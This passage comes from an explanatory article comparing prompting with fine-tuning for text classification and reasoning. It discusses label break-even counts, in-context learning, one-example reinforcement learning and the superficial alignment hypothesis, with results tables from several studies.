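At the bottom of the band, though, the prompt saves only 100 labels. About 60% of the area comes from the top third of the band, where both curves flatten and each extra point of accuracy takes many labels. The average advantage of 383 labels therefore doesn't mean that a prompt with 10 labels does as well as a head with 393.

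### Results, and answer words without meaning

Le Scao and Rush also ran a control that replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. The model then has to learn from the labelled examples which name stands for which label. The table gives average advantages, measured in training examples, with the researchers' error ranges. Two tasks have no control because their answers aren't single words.

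| Task | Prompt over head | Real answer words over names | Names over head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: entailment | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC: questions about a passage | 384 ± 378 | 74 ± 56 | 309 ± 320 |
| COPA: causes and effects | 288 ± 242 | | |
| RTE: entailment | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 281 ± 137 | | |
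| CB: entailment | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC: whether a word keeps its meaning | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

The prompt helped on every task except WiC. The advantage depends partly on the size of the dataset, because a longer learning curve leaves room for larger differences. The 3,506 examples on MNLI are less than 1% of its training set, while the 90 on CB are nearly half of the 200 examples available for training.

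The meaning of the answer words accounted for almost all of the advantage on CB but, on average, almost none of it on MNLI. The real words did help when there were few MNLI examples, but with more examples the model learned to use the names instead. The advantage that remains with names could come from the wording of the pattern or from using a pretrained output layer instead of a random head, and the control doesn't separate the two. On RTE, the model with names did worse than the one with a head, so neither reliably helps.

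### How firm the numbers are

For each training set size, Le Scao and Rush plot the best score from any run with that many examples or fewer. The resulting curves never fall, so readers can easily see how many examples a given score requires, and an occasional failed run has little effect. But someone who trains a classifier only once should expect a typical score, which is lower than the best of four. Taking the best score also favours the method whose results vary more. Results with a head vary considerably, so this way of plotting may understate how much a prompt helps in a single run.

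The main results also favour the prompt by using the best of several patterns for each task, although changing the pattern usually made less difference than changing the seed. The counts leave out 50 to 500 labelled examples per task that the researchers kept for validation.

"How Many Data Points Is a Prompt Worth?" estimates its error ranges by leaving out one of the four head runs and one of the four prompt runs, recalculating the advantage, and taking the standard deviation over all 16 combinations. These combinations share most of their runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even within the reported ranges, the advantage on COPA could be close to zero.

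On MultiRC, the model with a head never did better than always giving the most common label, even with all 919 training examples, so the two curves' score ranges barely overlap. Le Scao and Rush instead use the whole region between the curves and describe the result as a lower bound. It isn't clear from the scores whether the head needed more examples or failed to train.

### How many labels it takes to overtake a prompt

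RoBERTa-large needs fine-tuning to do these tasks well, but larger models can often do them from a prompt alone. A larger model's prompted score serves as a fixed baseline, and the break-even point is the number of labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to exceed it.

In 2024, Pecher and colleagues tested how many labelled examples a small model needs to break even with a larger one on eight datasets. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa 100 times at each training size and compared them with larger models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The table compares the best model of each kind. A small model wins "reliably" when its mean score minus one standard deviation is above the larger model's mean plus one standard deviation.

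| Dataset | To beat a prompt without examples, on average | Reliably | To beat a prompt with examples, on average | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC: same meaning or not | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA: grammatical or not | 350 | 700 | 500 | Never |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | Never |
| AG News: four topics | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
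| TREC: six question types | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS: seven kinds of request | 30 | 40 | 50 | Never |
| DBpedia: 14 topics | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Their headline average of 100 labels isn't close to any of the eight figures for a prompt without examples. Fine-tuning needed far more labels on the four two-class tasks than on the other four, but the number of classes may not be the reason. The two-class tasks include grammar and reading comprehension, while the others mostly ask for a topic or a type of request, which can often be identified from a few words. The number of labels a model needs varies widely between tasks, as Je and Raffel's learning curves also showed.

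Newer prompted models take more labelled examples to overtake. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared two fine-tuned models with Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The fine-tuned models were DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT, and Qwen3.5-4B, tuned with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights. The table gives the range of labelled examples in which each fine-tuned model first clearly overtook Jev.

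| Dataset | Classes | DeBERTa-v3-large | Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: hate speech | 3 | 100–250 labels | At most 100 |
| FPB: financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | At most 100 |
| TREC-6: question type | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64: requests to a home assistant | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150: requests to an assistant | 150 | Not even with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

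Both studies include classifying questions by type. In 2024, a small fine-tuned model outperformed the best prompt with about 30 labels. In 2026, DeBERTa needed about 765, by the most comparable estimate. Since DeBERTa-v3-large is a stronger model than the ones Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned, the increase probably comes from improvements in the prompted models. The ranking by number of classes has also reversed. With 100 labels, 50 of the 150 classes in CLINC150 have no training example, whereas Jev receives a name and a description for every class it has to consider.

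A low break-even point can also mean that the prompted model is poor. On hate speech, Jev had an F1 score of only 0.51, averaged over the three classes, against 0.70 for DeBERTa trained on all the data. All these counts exclude the validation labels. When Iqbal and colleagues counted those labels towards the label budget, Qwen no longer clearly overtook Jev on CLINC150.

### What the labels still add

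*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested Jev on 46 English test sets from recently published papers. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. Those 12 include all eight test sets where the researchers hadn't trained their method on the paper's own labels, but only four of the 38 where they had.

They then took 13 tasks on which Jev fell short and measured how much of the gap to the published method could be closed with 500 training labels. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed 97% in the median case. RoBERTa or DeBERTa closed 59%. Keeping Jev's weights fixed and using the labels to improve the questions closed 72%. This last method used between 876 and 1,500 labels per task, including validation labels.

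According to Šuppa and Kopčan, Jev fell short most often because annotators followed a convention that can't be inferred from the label's name. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. The film website could have the same problem if its editor counts "good fun but forgettable" as unfavourable. The editor might be able to convey that convention with a few dozen labelled reviews or with a sentence in the prompt.

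Adding such sentences to the prompts raised scores by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the fully improved questions. Unstated conventions are therefore only part of what the labels supplied. A language model drafted the list of causes, and one of the researchers checked it.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports results for classifying violent attacks by type. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash with only a prompt had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for a fine-tuned relative of BERT. On attacks that the annotators had labelled "Unknown", Gemini scored 0.07 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.65. A model can't predict from general knowledge of attacks when these annotators gave up on finding a type.

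Ordinary film reviews have fewer hidden conventions. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), one pretrained model classified film-review sentences from SST-2 with 93.0% accuracy when prompted and 94.2% after fine-tuning on up to 8,192 labels. In the same comparison, the model told subjective sentences from objective ones with 81.7% accuracy when prompted and 97.4% after fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt

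If the editor has only 16 labelled reviews, the website can fine-tune a model on them or put them in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In early comparisons, in-context learning did better than fine-tuning on text unlike the training examples, but these mostly compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models about 500 times smaller.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same number of examples. The study used seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and ten random samples of 16 examples from each dataset. The fine-tuned models also used a prompt and had no new head. The two methods had similar accuracy on new examples from the same dataset. On paraphrases, both often failed, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models were more accurate than always giving the more common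 label.

The researchers also tested the entailment models on HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words even when neither sentence entails the other, so a model that judges entailment by shared words does badly on it. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average lead on HANS, in percentage points.

| Model size | After 16 examples from RTE | After 16 examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
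| 6.7 billion weights | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Mosbach et al. conclude that fine-tuning is better even for the largest model, but this seems to depend on using HANS itself to choose when to stop training. For the runs in the table, they chose when to stop by accuracy on the original dataset, and fine-tuning's lead disappears at 30 billion parameters.

In-context learning has a clear advantage over fine-tuning when a model has to draw conclusions from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. One set consisted of 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. When the sentences named a person and then gave a description, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name for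 a description, but the model with the same sentences in its prompt almost always did.

The training data contained the information needed to answer the reversed question, but the fine-tuned model couldn't use it in that direction. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and logical consequences of the facts, then added these to the fine-tuning data, which required no extra labels. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning, and sometimes better. The reversal problem matters less for sorting film reviews, because the model has to classify new reviews, not answer reversed questions about the training reviews.

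More examples in the prompt can also make a model less accurate. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide whether a software requirement describes a function of the software or a quality such as speed, and put up to 160 labelled examples in the prompt. On the larger of their two datasets, four of the seven models, including GPT-4o, did best with about 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model got worse from the start.

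A learning curve that rises and then falls reaches some scores at two sizes, so "the number of examples needed" can be ambiguous. Pecher and colleagues saw the same decline and, like Le Scao and Rush, reported the best score up to each size. In most of Tang and colleagues' tests, a program also picked the examples most similar to each new sentence. The editor would then have to label the whole pool of sentences the program picks from, which can be much larger than the number in any one prompt.

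Examples in the prompt also cost money every time someone uses the classifier. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that on DBpedia, adding examples raised GPT-4o's average input from 181 to 757 tokens, but GPT-4o still did not outperform the best fine-tuned model. A million classifications cost $7 to $11 with the fine-tuned models and $463 to $2,702 with the prompted ones.

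### A thousand examples, or one

Fine-tuning on a very small dataset can change a model's behaviour far beyond the texts in that dataset. In 2023, LIMA fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 examples and made it strong at following instructions. In 2025, s1 and LIMO achieved similar results in mathematical reasoning with at most about 1,000 worked solutions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the number of training examples to one. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tries to solve a problem many times, and a program checks only the final answers. Training then makes solutions that scored above average more likely. The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and average scores across six tests.

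| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209, including the single problem | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of the problems that worked well for training gives the wind's pressure on a sail at one speed and asks what speed would produce another pressure. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The official label, 12.8, is slightly wrong, but the model still improved at mathematics when trained on it. Before this training, the model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts.

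Trained on a single problem, the model soon got the training answer right almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. When it eventually overfitted, its solutions to the training problem turned into unreadable text in several languages, mixed with correct calculations, while its solutions to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

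Many researchers think that such small datasets bring out abilities the model already has. The argument goes as follows:

1. After training on a few examples, the model solves many problems that those examples don't explain.
2. The examples contain too little information to teach the missing steps.
3. The ability to solve those problems must therefore come mostly from pretraining.

The experiments with one problem support this. Nearly any problem from the set of 1,209 worked, and training on a problem from one field, such as geometry, often improved results in others, such as algebra. Two problems that the model hardly ever solved were exceptions, as expected if training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does already. Wang and colleagues also trained the model without checking any answers, rewarding only greater variety in its output. That alone raised the MATH500 score by 27.4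 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on the single problem.

Part of the gain comes from learning to present answers in the required format. A model that works out 12.7 but writes it in the wrong place gets no credit, so its original score of 36.0% understates its ability. Wang and colleagues found that learning the format explains much of the improvement from some problems, as well as from the full set.

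Training on one example may still teach the model something new. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times in every training step, or over a million times in total, and it may have learned from its own successes and failures. The label count doesn't include these attempts. Other critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, which it shouldn't do if the model already has the full ability.

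Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute with a definition. They measure the complexity of a task by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then ask how long the program has to be if it can use a pretrained model's weights:

information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with it

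If the second program is short, little is missing from the model. The program might contain a prompt, a small set of weight changes, or a compressed set of training examples. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so the researchers look for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on it. On some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction-following, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results. That is about half the size of the editor's 200 reviews as plain text.

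Their results also give the critics some support. With a model fresh from pretraining, reaching the best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers trained the model further, far shorter programs were enough. Pretraining had made strong performance possible, but the later training made it much easier to reach. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. A 50-word prompt is a short program, but someone may need thousands of labelled examples to find the best 50 words.

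### When there is no from-scratch equivalent

A network trained from scratch with reinforcement learning may never match the model that trained on one problem, however many problems it is given. A network with random weights produces random tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a correct answer takes five particular ones in a row, the chance of producing it at any given point is about 1 in 10²⁵. Every attempt fails, so no attempt does better than average and training has nothing to reinforce. Accuracy stays at zero with one problem or a million, so these results can't be converted into a data multiplier, meaning the number of problems the untrained network would need for each one the pretrained model used.

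Fine-tuning on written answers is different, because even a randomly initialised network can learn from text that someone else wrote. With enough instructions and answers, a network trained from scratch might match LIMA, but it would have to learn from them all the grammar, facts and other knowledge that LIMA got from pretraining. The multiplier would then mostly measure how much text a network needs to learn a language, rather than how hard it is to learn to follow instructions.

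A more informative baseline is the same pretrained model with the best available prompt and its answer format corrected. Any remaining difference is then due to the training examples and the training done on them.
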